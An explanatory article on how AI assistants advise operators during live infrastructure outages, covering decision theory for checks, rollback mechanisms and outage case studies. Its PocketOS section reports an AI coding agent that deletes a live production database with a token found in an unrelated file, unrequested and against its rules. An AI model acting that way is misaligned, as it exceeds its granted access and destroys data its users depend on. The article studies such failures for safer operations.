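# How AI assistants should guide operators through live infrastructure outages

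## What a live outage is and what an assistant can do in one

An outage is a period in which a computer service or network fails its users, such as when a shop's website stops taking payments or a hospital's staff cannot open patient records. The engineer responsible for the system, the operator, has to decide what to do while the organization loses money or users go without the service, usually knowing only part of what has gone wrong. Many operators now turn to an AI assistant, a program that uses a language model to read the system's records, suggest a diagnosis and write commands. A wrong command on a live system can lengthen the outage or start a second one, so it matters how cautious the assistant is and how open it is about the limits of what it knows.

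### One outage from alert to written review

In an invented example, an online ticket shop sends payment requests to a bank through two routers, devices that pass traffic between networks. Routers A and B each carry half of the payments. At 14:02 an engineer wants to block an outside address that keeps probing the network. She opens router B's command line, where operators control the device by typing instructions, and adds a filter to its configuration, the stored settings that determine how it treats traffic. On many routers, a filter drops by default any traffic that its lines don't allow. She forgets the line that allows everything else, so router B begins to discard the bank's replies and half of the shop's payments fail.

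The shop's monitoring software records metrics, which are numbers measured at regular intervals. One of them is the share of payments that fail each minute. At 14:05 that share crosses a threshold, and the software sends an alert to the phone of the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond. *Incident Management Guide*, a primer from Google by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, recommends alerts on what users experience over alerts on a system's internal behavior. That rule is sensible, but it means the operator learns from the alert what is broken, not why.

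The operator next triages the outage by working out how many customers are affected, how badly, and whether anyone else needs to wake up. To diagnose the problem, he reads the logs, time-stamped lines of text in which programs and devices record events, and finds that every failed payment went through router B. He may have a runbook, a set of written steps for diagnosing or mitigating a known kind of failure. On router B's command line, he runs a read-only check, a command meant to report a system's state without changing it. The output lists the router's recent configuration changes, with the 14:02 edit at the top.

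The operator can now choose among several mitigations, which are actions that restore service whether or not anyone has found or repaired the underlying cause. He can send all payments through router A, if it has the capacity. He can do a rollback, which returns router B's configuration to the earlier version that worked. Or he can restart router B, but the filter will come back if his colleague saved her change. The options also differ in blast radius, the part of the system that an action can harm if it goes wrong. If the shop's telephones also run through router B, a restart cuts them off, but rerouting the payments doesn't affect them. Rerouting is also a reversible action, meaning that the operator can undo it quickly and completely, using steps he knows before he starts. A rollback is usually reversible too, though it can undo someone else's good change along with the bad one.

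By 14:20 payments are working again. The next morning, the first engineer makes the repair by adding the missing line to her filter and tests it on a spare router. Finally, the team writes a review, called a postmortem. Crume and colleagues want the team to start it as soon as the incident is over and to keep it free of blame, on the assumption that everyone involved meant well. They also want it to cover detection and coordination as well as the fault.

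### Who does what

In the ticket shop, one person did everything. In larger outages people have to divide the work, and many technology companies base their roles on the Incident Command System, which American firefighters devised in 1968 for wildfires. An incident commander directs the response. *Different Roles*, part of the public manual of the on-call software company PagerDuty, says that the commander collects proposals, delegates every repair and is "NOT a resolver". The subject matter expert, normally the on-call engineer for the affected service, resolves the problem and reports the service's condition, the actions it needs and the support required to take them. A scribe keeps the timeline, and liaisons deal with customers and the rest of the company.

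At Google, the operations lead types the commands. According to *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, the commander holds every role until somebody else takes it over. A lone engineer at three in the morning is therefore both commander and expert. That engineer has the most reason to consult an assistant and has nobody at hand to contradict the assistant.

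### Why mitigation usually comes before the cause

Google's rule is to stop the harm first and look for the cause afterwards, unless the cause turns up early. Damage grows with every minute that users go without the service, while most of the evidence about the cause will still be in the logs an hour later. The handbook recommends "generic mitigations" that a responder can apply before understanding the fault, such as rolling back a recent release if the trouble began with it, or steering traffic away from a region if the errors are all there. It also calls them blunt instruments that may disrupt other things.

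One of the handbook's cases shows what can happen when a team has none ready. An engineer in London received an alert at 6:41 one morning because customers in Europe could not create new clusters, groups of machines that run software on Google's Kubernetes service. A senior colleague compared that day's release with the timing of the alerts and ruled it out as the cause. At 9:56 the team found a plausible culprit, a corrupt file on Docker Hub, an outside library of software packages. Engineers began rebuilding their own software to fetch the file from somewhere else, which took about an hour. They were 90% done when they found a second place that needed the same change and had to start again. Meanwhile, another engineer looking for a shortcut found that the clusters were already fetching Google's own copy of the file, which was the corrupt one. The team responsible deleted that copy at 11:59,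 and the errors stopped within minutes. Cluster creation had failed for 6 hours and 40 minutes, and for an hour and a half of that time the responders had been working from a diagnosis that was nearly right but mistaken about where the clusters were getting the file.

Mitigation can also give people a false sense of security, so once the harm stops they still have to find the cause. In 2017 a bug made Google's home speakers request voice-recognition files about 50 times too often, which pushed them over a traffic limit. Mitigation stopped the harm three times, but the company kept installing the faulty version on more speakers without knowing the cause, and over one weekend in June users lost half of their requests. Google concluded that the team should have halted the installation after the first mitigation until it understood the fault.

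### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

Assistants differ in how much they may do. Some only read the logs and metrics and give advice, while the operator types every command that changes anything. Splunk, a monitoring company, describes its "AI SRE" (site reliability engineer, the job of keeping services running) as finding the probable cause and supplying a step-by-step recovery guide. Other assistants act after approval. The Ops Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presents the exact operation, its target and the rollback steps, and runs nothing until a person agrees. Autonomous assistants act without waiting for approval and then report what they did.

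Microsoft sells all three arrangements in one product. *Execute mitigations* describes a read-only mode in which agents never take action, and says that commands that only query the system run immediately, without approval. *Run modes* illustrates the other two with sample messages. In Review mode, the agent reports that a web service is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for someone to click Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, the agent reports that it has already restarted the service. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production (the systems that customers use) and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle any familiar pattern alone. However, incident response plans default to Autonomous mode.

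Practitioners disagree about how much an assistant should be allowed to do during an outage. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, an incident consultancy, argued in a question-and-answer session for read-only access during incidents (Salter, 2026, *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*). Long said that any power to change the system that is great enough to be useful is likely to be dangerous too. The start-up NeuBird, by contrast, launched a product in December that makes an agent the incident commander and calls on people when it needs their judgment (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). So far, the only account of how well it works comes from the company.

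When an assistant advises or acts after approval, a person stands between it and the system, unlike in full autonomy. That person is a safeguard only to the extent that the assistant's text gives them grounds for saying no. An operator who pastes in a command without understanding it, or clicks Approve because the proposal is confidently worded, has in effect switched to autonomous mode. The content and wording of the advice therefore matter most in these two modes.

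By the end of 2026 such tools are common. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reported a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. In it, 62% said they frequently rely on AI agents to work out why systems broke, more than half said they have no way to measure whether the agents are right, and 14% said recovery became slower after agents arrived. In Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), 84% of 300 decision-makers were comfortable with an AI that recommends a fix, but only 56% with one that changes code or configuration. Splunk and Grafana Labs both sell tools of this kind, and the answers are self-reported. An operator does not need a special product. *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), from CNCF, an industry body for cloud software, points out that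 general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already investigate problems on Kubernetes.

### Three behaviors in question

At 14:08 in the ticket shop example, the operator has read the logs but has not yet looked at router B. He asks an assistant, "Half our payments have timed out since 14:05, all of them through router B, a Nokia. What do I type to fix it?" The replies below are invented.

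The first behavior is to prefer reversible steps, starting with checks that change nothing. An assistant without it might reply, "Restart router B; that clears most faults like this." One with it would reply, "First list the configuration changes on B since 14:00, which alters nothing. If router A has room, move the payments there. You can move them back at any time." The restart would have cut off the telephones without fixing the fault, because the filter was saved and would still have been there afterward.

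The second is to flag uncertainty. Instead of saying "The bank's link to router B has failed", an assistant can say "I think a recent change on B is the most likely cause, at perhaps 70%, but a fault at the bank's end of that link would look the same from here. The list of changes should help us tell which it is." The number is useful only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that claims it makes with 70% confidence are right about seven times in ten. Such warnings are especially useful for diagnoses. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk on using Claude in incidents, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rates AI as superhuman at observing logs but finds that it still struggles to tell causation from correlation (Palcuie, 2026). In the ticket shop outage, a change at 14:02 followed by failures at 14:05 pointed to the cause, but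 the same correlation could be a coincidence in another outage.

The third behavior is to avoid bluffing about vendor-specific configuration, meaning commands and settings that vary with a device's maker, operating system and version. An assistant bluffs when it presents a command, setting or diagnosis as known although it hasn't verified it and has weak grounds for it. Here the bluff could be, "Type `rollback configuration last 1` and the router will restore its previous version." That command is real, but it is for routers that run Cisco's IOS XR software, and this router is a Nokia. An honest reply would be, "Nokia routers can keep earlier configurations, but I am not sure of the restore command on your version. Run `show version` and paste the result, or look up rollback in the manual for that version." The router may reject the Cisco command, which wastes a minute, or, worse, accept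 it and do something different.

All three take time. A check delays the fix, and in the ticket shop an immediate rollback would have been the right move. The manual is slow to read in the middle of an outage. Caveats lengthen a reply, and an assistant that hedged every line would be little help. Long complained about AI in incidents partly because judging its "wall of text" takes far more effort than judging a colleague's terse remark.

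### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Decision theory can show when a check is worth the delay it causes, but the probabilities and losses have to come from elsewhere. Reports on real outages show the steps by which a single command caused damage, but companies seldom write about risky commands that worked, so these reports are poor evidence of how often acting hastily succeeds. Studies of engineers at work show what they check under pressure and whether they follow their runbooks.

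Records of assistants in daily use are the most direct evidence, since they involve real operators with something to lose. They are also hard to interpret, because teams that adopt an assistant tend to change other things at the same time. In tests on emulated systems, researchers plant faults in a working copy of a system. They know the right answer and can run the same failure a hundred times with different assistants, but no customers are waiting for a fix. Training experiments instead test whether developers can instill a behavior such as admitting ignorance, and how much less helpful the assistant becomes as a result.

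## When checking first pays and when it does not

At 14:08 the ticket shop's operator suspects router B but has not yet looked at it. He can act on the suspicion at once, or he can first spend two minutes listing the router's recent changes while half of the payments keep failing. Decision theorists treat this as a question about the value of information. A check is worth making if it saves more time on average than it takes.

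### The basic inequality

Let *p* be the probability that the suspected cause is right, *c* the minutes that a decisive check takes, and *k* the minutes lost if the action is wrong. The loss *k* includes the time to carry out the action, notice that it hasn't helped, undo it and repair any new damage. Assume for now that the check always gives the right answer.

An operator who checks first spends *c* minutes every time. One who acts first loses nothing if the suspicion is right and *k* minutes if it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The correct repair takes the same time either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Acting without the check is better only if

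(1 − *p*) × *k* < *c*,

which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*k*.

If a check takes 2 minutes and a wrong rollback wastes 5, the operator should check first when they are less than 60% confident that the rollback is right. At 50% confidence, rolling back immediately wastes 2.5 minutes on average, which is longer than the check takes. At 70%, it wastes only 1.5 minutes on average, so the operator should roll back without checking.

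Suppose he is considering a reload, which restarts the whole router. If the reload is wrong, he loses 130 minutes, 10 for the restart and 120 while the shop's telephones recover. The break-even confidence rises to about 98.5%. Even at 95% confidence, skipping the two-minute check loses 6.5 minutes on average.

*k* should include the telephone outage, even though a reload cuts off the telephones whether or not the diagnosis is right. If the diagnosis is right, the operator will reload the router after the check anyway, so checking first can prevent the telephone outage only when the diagnosis is wrong. Minutes are a stand-in for harm, so while half of the payments are failing, a minute in which all of them fail should count as two.

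Because *k* is an average, a rare disaster can make up most of it. Suppose a mistaken restart usually wastes 5 minutes, but one time in twenty the router stays down for eight hours. Then *k* is about 29 minutes, and the break-even point for a two-minute check is 93% instead of 60%. An operator who has done ten such restarts has a 60% chance of never having seen the bad outcome, so he will probably greatly underestimate *k*.

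### When the repair is the quickest test

If *k* is smaller than *c*, the inequality holds for any *p*, and checking first never saves time. Suppose moving the payments to router A takes 30 seconds, the failure rate shows within a minute whether the move helped, and moving them back takes another 30 seconds. A wrong guess then loses at most two minutes. A three-minute check takes longer to show whether router B is involved, and it doesn't restore any payments.

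This is the reasoning behind Google's generic mitigations. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repair cloud services without human help, and they likewise don't wait for root-cause analysis before mitigating. The operator does learn less from a trial repair than from a diagnosis. If payments recover on router A, he still doesn't know what is wrong with B, and if he changed two things at once, he won't know which one worked.

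The inequality also limits how much checking is worthwhile. All of an operator's checks together can't save more than (1 − *p*) × *k* minutes on average, which is two minutes for the rollback at 60% confidence. An assistant that asks for five two-minute checks before recommending the rollback adds ten minutes to the outage to prevent a mistake that would have added five. This harm is easy to overlook afterwards because nobody typed a wrong command.

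An assistant can also make checks faster. If it reads router B's list of changes in 15 seconds, where the operator needs two minutes, the break-even confidence for rolling back without checking rises from 60% to 95%. A check that runs while the operator prepares the rollback adds almost no delay. A fast assistant therefore has less reason than a person to skip the check.

### Checks that give wrong answers

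Real checks can mislead in both directions. Let *f* be the chance that the check confirms a wrong suspicion, *m* the chance that it rejects a right one, and *d* the minutes lost when an operator abandons the correct repair because of it. Acting at once is now better if

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *k* < *c* + *p* × *m* × *d*.

The left side now counts only the wrong actions the check catches, and the right side includes the time lost to its false alarms. With *f* at 20%, *m* at 10% and *d* at 10 minutes, the break-even point falls from 60% to 40% for the rollback, but only from 98.5% to about 97% for the reload. A mediocre check is often not worth making before a low-risk, reversible action, but it is still worth making before a dangerous one.

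Some checks give the same result whichever of two causes is at fault. In the ticket shop, confirming again that every failed payment went through router B can't show whether the new filter or the bank's link is to blame, so *f* is 100% and the check is worthless. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, recommends keeping several hypotheses open and running at least one test that could disprove the favorite before any change with a broad blast radius. Listing the changes on router B is such a test, because a recent edit can't be the cause if nobody has touched the router since the day before.

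The tool that performs the check may be faulty. On Cisco's IOS XR, the command `show commit changes diff` should list how a proposed configuration differs from the running one. In *Broken commit diff on Cisco IOS XR*, Bernat warned engineers never to trust it. An October 2025 update lists the problems as fixed in releases 24.4.2 and 25.1.1, and in 24.2.21 with a patch. An assistant needs the router's release number before it recommends this check.

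### How far an operator can undo an action

The size of *k* depends largely on how completely the operator can undo the action. Most actions can be only partly undone.

| Kind of action | Example | What the operator can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data already collected | Opening a graph of failed payments | Nothing but time |
| Querying a live device | Asking a router for a long listing | Processing power the device needed for traffic |
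| A change that undoes itself | A configuration on a timed trial | Whatever fails before the timer runs out |
| A change with a known manual undo | Moving payments to router A | The same, and the undo needs working access |
| A restart | Reloading router B | Open connections and anything held only in memory |
| Destruction | Deleting data that has no copy | The data |

A harmless-sounding command can belong lower in this table than its name suggests. Cisco cautions that saving an IOS XR router's running configuration to a file is "CPU intensive". The save doesn't change how the router treats traffic, but it could worsen an outage caused by an overloaded router. `clear logging` doesn't change the configuration either, but it empties the log buffer, which may hold the only record of the fault. In 2021, Facebook disconnected its own network with a command its engineers had meant to check spare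 capacity.

Operators are tempted to restart because it often works, but a restart also erases the state that would have explained the fault. If the fault returns an hour later, the operator has to start again with no evidence from the first failure. Copying the logs to another machine before restarting usually takes a minute and saves much of that evidence.

Actions with the same name can also differ in risk. Bilal and colleagues rate a failover, a switch to a standby copy, as generally low-risk for a web front end that stores no data of its own. But changing which copy of a database is primary can disturb the order of records or lose some of them. Bilal and colleagues rate changes to a database's structure, broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits as high-risk.

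### Undo mechanisms and where they fail

**Timed rollback.** Many routers can put a new configuration on trial. On Junos, Juniper's operating system, the procedure in Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* runs as follows:

1. The operator edits a candidate configuration, a draft that doesn't yet affect traffic.
2. He types `commit check`, and the router looks for syntax errors in the draft.
3. He types `commit confirmed 5`, and the router runs the draft for five minutes. If he leaves out the number, the trial lasts ten.
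4. He tests whether payments go through and whether he can still reach the router.
5. He types `commit` to keep the change. If he does nothing, the router returns to the previous configuration on its own.

The automatic return protects operators who lock themselves out. When DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, a thread on a network engineers' mailing list, suggested undoing a bad commit by typing `rollback 1`, another engineer objected that this doesn't help if the change has cut your connection to the router. Without the timer, somebody may then have to drive to the building, whereas the timer limits a lockout to ten minutes by default. If that cuts *k* from 130 minutes to 10, the break-even point for a two-minute check drops from 98.5% to 80%.

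The mechanism has several risks. During the trial, `commit check` also makes the change permanent, so if an assistant suggests it as a harmless extra check, an operator who runs it loses the automatic rollback. Up to 32 people can edit the shared draft at once, and an ordinary commit activates everyone's unfinished edits along with the repair. An operator can avoid this by opening the session with `configure private`. If the operator forgets to confirm, the router undoes a working repair, but according to DeLong, `rollback 1` restores it.

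The trial has to last long enough to test the change. Netgate's *Configuration Rollback*, for its TNSR router software, advises setting the timer to at least ten minutes if a change takes five minutes to make and five to verify. On TNSR, the timer also disappears if the router restarts or crashes, which a bad change might cause. If a fault takes an hour to appear, any sensible trial will have ended by then.

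Engineers can't carry the syntax over from one maker to another. On Junos, `commit confirmed 30` starts a 30-minute trial, but in Cisco's reference for IOS XR release 3.7, the same words start a 30-second one. An assistant that remembers only that the command takes a number could therefore shorten a trial sixtyfold. The Cisco reference calls the argument "minutes" but gives a permitted range of 30 to 300 seconds. Cisco's *Configuring General Router Features*, a guide for one family of IOS XR routers, gives the unit as seconds. Ansible, a tool for configuring many devices at once, describes its IOS XR timeout as "seconds or minutes". Defaults also differ. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* gives a default of 300 seconds for the OcNOS system. On Nokia routers like the shop's, programs can request a confirmed commit through NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring devices. The default there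 is 600 seconds, and an option keeps the trial running if the program's session ends.

An ordinary rollback has no timer and depends on which commits the router has kept. IOS XR keeps the last 100, and Cisco notes that a rollback succeeds only if the old configuration is compatible with the current software. After an upgrade, the configuration the operator wants may no longer load.

**Configuration checks.** A syntax check finds misspelled or misplaced commands. It would have passed the ticket shop's filter, because a filter without the line that allows other traffic is still valid syntax. Programs such as Batfish go further by building a model of the network from the proposed configuration, which engineers can use to check whether the bank's replies would still reach the shop. Bilal and colleagues point out that such a result holds only for the properties and conditions in the model. They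 add that a sound final configuration can still cause trouble while routers are switching to it, because they adopt the change at different moments and may briefly send traffic in circles.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. In Kubernetes, `--dry-run=client` only prints the request, while `--dry-run=server` sends it to the cluster to be checked without storing anything. Either can expose a mistyped name, but neither shows whether the program will crash once it starts or run out of memory under load.

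A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. Restoring it erases everything recorded since then, such as ticket sales, so the longer an operator waits to restore, the more data is lost. A snapshot taken after the fault began may also contain the fault.

Draining traffic means steering users away from a suspect device while leaving it switched on. This preserves the evidence, and the operator can reverse it by letting the traffic back. But it needs spare capacity. If router A can't carry all the payments, the drain turns a partial outage into a full one. Draining also fails when the traffic itself is the problem, because the fault moves with the traffic.

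### Rules for choosing a mitigation

Bilal and colleagues give a general template for choosing among such actions, which they label as a proposal. An organization first lists the mitigations it permits, dividing them into a low-risk set with well-tested rollback paths and a high-risk set. It writes the division into its policy in advance instead of leaving it to the assistant's prompt. The assistant then proposes the action *a* that minimizes

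Impact(*a*) + λ × Risk(*a*), subject to *g*(*a*, *E*, Π) = 1.

λ is the weight given to risk, *E* is the evidence so far and Π is the organization's policy. The gate *g* is a control outside the assistant that returns 1 to allow an action, and an action it blocks is ruled out whatever its score. The survey leaves impact and risk for each user to define. In the ticket shop, impact could be the minutes of failed payments still to come if the action works, and risk could be (1 − *p*) × *k*. With *p* at 70% and λ at 1, rerouting might score 1 + 0.6, the rollback 3 + 1.5 and the reload 10 + 39. Rerouting has the lowest, and so the best, score, but the gate blocks it until the evidence shows that router A has spare capacity. The operator can take a few seconds to read A's load, which opens the gate, or roll back at once.

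The template ranks mitigations but does not account for the time and effort of one more check. The survey addresses this with budgets for time and tool use, and with stop rules that make an agent hand over to a person when the budget runs out, required evidence is missing or observations keep contradicting one another. A fixed budget is easier to enforce than the inequality but cruder, because the inequality allows more checking before a reload than before a reroute. The greater weakness is the lack of tests. None of the 13 working systems in the survey demonstrated an independently assessed rollback mechanism.

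STRATUS puts a related rule, transactional no-regression, into software. It measures the severity of a system's condition as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines, and counts a total crash as infinite. Each attempted repair then goes through these steps:

1. The agent records the present state and its severity.
2. It runs a sequence of at most 20 commands.
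3. It measures severity again. If the figure is no higher than before, the change stays.
4. If the figure is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent takes back the commands in reverse order.

STRATUS keeps only changes that don't raise severity, so no finished attempt can leave the system worse than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each attempt is limited in length, and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To help meet the last assumption, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

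The guarantee is narrower than its name suggests. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a failed repair raises severity from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The formal record shows 15 throughout, even though customers experience the rise to 30. The researchers acknowledge that some changes, such as those involving outside systems, can't be perfectly undone. The lock also restricts only the system's own agents, so if an engineer makes a good change by hand during the attempt, the undo could erase it.

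Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of planted faults in emulated cloud systems. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of the 13 faults in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the best competing agent. It repaired 50.0% of the 18 faults in ITBench, compared with 9.2%. The ITBench result is weak evidence about real outages, because in eight of those problems the planted fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected program.

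The most useful evidence comes from testing STRATUS without retries or undo. Limited to a single attempt, it repaired only 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab faults, so its first guess was right about 15% of the time. It repaired 3 when it could try again but not undo the previous attempt, and 9 when it could do both. It succeeded in most cases because it could easily undo a wrong guess. However, it was slower, averaging 812 seconds per problem against 223 for the best competitor. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model that guesses right more often would need undo less.

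Other designs restrict which actions an agent can take. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), agents can choose only from seven kinds of recovery action, and a separate program validates each proposal before it runs, so the design's safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot with 4 to 20 runs per condition, compared ways of connecting an agent to a network. A higher-level interface, which applies changes as transactions, raised the success rate but didn't change how often the agent harmed neighboring users. The network's existing separation between users contained that harm. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that places STRATUS among the new rollback mechanisms for agents, also finds that most of the evidence for such practices comes from code repositories and test systems.

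### Whether operators have time for such sums

Operators will not do this calculation during an outage, but *c* and *k* depend mostly on the action, so the team can put them in a runbook in advance. The ratio *c*/*k* is the highest share of wrong guesses at which acting without checking still makes sense. For a two-minute check, that share is 40% if a mistake wastes 5 minutes, 10% if it wastes 20 and 1.5% if it wastes 130. The runbook can turn this into plain instructions, such as "if you think it's the release, roll back now" or "never reload before listing the recent changes".

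Rough estimates are good enough for most decisions, because a wrong choice loses much time only when the two sides of the inequality are far apart. Rolling back without the check at 50% confidence, where the two sides are close, wastes half a minute on average. Reloading without the check at 70% confidence loses 39 minutes on average to save two, and no plausible correction to the estimates would make skipping the check the better choice.

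The objection is stronger against *p*. The operator's own figure is a guess made under stress, and an assistant's figure is only as good as its calibration, which developers can improve with scoring rules that reward honest confidence. To justify skipping the check before the reload, the assistant would have to be right more than 98.5% of the time when it sounds sure. Distinguishing that accuracy from 95% takes a couple of hundred past diagnoses of the same kind, and few teams have that many. When a mistake would do this much harm, the operator should make the two-minute check however confident the assistant is.

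## Outages caused or made worse by a command

A short check is worth making before any command that could cause hours of downtime, but operators will only think to make one if they see the danger. In the six cases below, a person or an AI agent either missed the danger or went ahead anyway.

Only GitLab's case clearly began as an outage, so it is the only one that certainly shows someone choosing a command under the pressure of one. The others show how a command does harm. At Facebook, Rogers and PocketOS, and in the case involving Claude Opus 5, the work was routine until the command caused the damage. At Amazon, an agent was reportedly fixing an "issue", but neither Amazon nor its critics have said whether customers had noticed it.

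### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab.com, a site where programmers store and discuss their code, kept its records in a database on one server, the primary. A second server, the secondary, held a continuously updated copy and served only to take over if the primary failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the load on the database rose at about 19:00 UTC, and many users could no longer post comments. The engineers suspected spam and needed several hours to bring the load down. They later found that part of the load came from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse.

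By about 23:00 the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had discarded records the secondary needed to catch up. To fix this, an engineer emptied the secondary's data directory and ran `pg_basebackup` to copy everything across again, but the program hung without useful output. After a few more tries, it reported that the primary allowed too few connections for copying. The engineers raised that limit from 3 to 32, but the database then would not restart until they cut a different setting from 8,000 to 2,000, and `pg_basebackup` still hung after that.

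At about 23:30 one engineer guessed that files left by the failed attempts in the secondary's data directory were blocking the copy. He meant to delete that directory but ran the command on the primary. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it. GitLab (2017) reported in its first note on the incident that about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

His guess about the files was probably wrong as well. `pg_basebackup` normally waits without printing anything until the primary starts sending data. A colleague who was away at the time knew this, but neither GitLab's runbooks nor the program's official documentation described it clearly.

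The engineers could not switch to the secondary because they had emptied it half an hour earlier. The folder for daily backups was empty too. The backup program was made for version 9.2 of the database software, but GitLab ran 9.6, so the program had been stopping with an error every day. The receiving mail server rejected its warning emails because they lacked the right signature. The engineers recovered most of the data from a copy that one of them had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The copy was on slow disks, so moving it back took around 18 hours. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

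An assistant that had followed the evening's work would have known that the secondary's directory should be almost empty. Before the engineer deleted it, the assistant could have suggested running `hostname` to confirm which server they were on and `du -sh` to check the directory's size. The second command would have shown about 300 GB, which would have revealed the mistake even to someone who had misread the server's name. The assistant could also have pointed out that the primary now held the only live copy, and asked the engineer to look for the previous night's backup before deleting anything on either machine. There was time for these checks, which take a minute or two, because the site could run without the secondary.

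The hanging program was harder to diagnose because the documentation didn't cover it, so an assistant would have had weak grounds for any explanation. "I don't know whether this silence is normal" would have been the honest answer, and more useful than a confident theory about leftover files.

After the outage, GitLab decided to make each server's name more obvious on the command line and to make recovery easier. It chose not to bar engineers from running dangerous commands, arguing that a safer delete command protects against only one of many ways to lose data.

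### Facebook, October 2021

On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook engineers ran a command meant to assess available capacity on the backbone, the private network that connects the company's data centers. The command took down every connection in the backbone. An auditing system should have stopped it but had a bug, according to the company's explanation quoted in Data Center Dynamics.

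Facebook's domain name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, then lost contact with the data centers and withdrew the announcements that other networks use to find them. The servers were still working, but nobody outside could reach them, according to Communications of the ACM. Instagram and WhatsApp went down with Facebook for about seven hours. Recovery was slow partly because the outage locked employees out of their offices and disabled the company's internal security login.

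The engineers evidently believed that the command would only measure something. Facebook has never published the command, the auditing tool or the bug, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers should have recognized the danger from the command's wording. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add.

A careful assistant would not necessarily have recognized this command as dangerous. Even without knowing about the bug, it could have asked whether the engineers could try the command on one link first, and how they would reach the routers if the backbone went down. An assistant that relied on the auditing tool would have been as wrong as the engineers were.

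### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and Internet companies. The fullest public account of its 2022 outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, published with many redactions.

Distribution routers in Rogers' network supplied the core routers with routes for sending traffic, and a filter limited how many routes they passed on. At 4:43 a.m. on July 8, during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, staff deleted the filter while tidying the configuration. The distribution routers then sent the core routers the routes for the whole Internet. Core equipment began failing within two minutes and had stopped carrying traffic by 4:58. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not reach 911.

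The staff believed the change was low-risk because Rogers' own process had rated it that way. Rogers had rated the first change in the series "High" and later ones "Medium". Its risk algorithm lowered the rating after earlier successes, so the sixth phase was rated "Low" and did not require laboratory tests or senior approval. But the earlier phases involved different tasks, so their success was poor evidence that deleting a routing filter was safe.

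Restoring the filter would have been a small job, but Rogers' engineers couldn't reach the distribution routers because their management network ran through the core that had just failed. The operations center had no backup link from another company, and most staff had Rogers phones. Staff took more than two hours to reach the operations center, and Rogers took nearly five hours to start sending out SIM cards from other carriers.

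Without the failed routers' logs, the engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They suspected two of the changes they had made that night. At first they worked on rolling back one of them and concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, although the fault was in the distribution routers. Rogers had not set up timed rollback on either kind of router. Xona Partners say it is unclear whether timed rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. It could have restored the filter without anyone logging in, but the core routers would already have crashed by then.

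Before the filter was deleted, an assistant with access to both sets of configurations could have found that the distribution routers' standard settings allowed Internet routes through to the core, and that the core routers had no limit on how many they would accept. It could have warned that the filter was keeping the Internet's routes out of the core, and recommended setting a limit on the core routers and testing the deletion in the lab first.

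The timing alone would have been a strong clue during the outage. The other suspected change had finished without trouble before the filter work started, whereas the core began to fail two minutes after the deletion. An assistant could have suggested checking the distribution routers first, while warning that the timing might be a coincidence. But the operations center was cut off, so the engineers could not have reached an assistant running in an outside data center. A company that plans to consult an AI during network failures needs either a separate connection to it or a model that runs on the company's premises.

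### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found credentials that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

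To do that, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

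When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked the volume or Railway's documentation. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane takes it for, because a language model asked to account for an action will write a plausible reason whether or not that reason produced the action. The agent's deletion request is firmer evidence. By Crane's account, nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule the agent quoted was about git, a program that tracks versions of code, but its purpose clearly covers a database.

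Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

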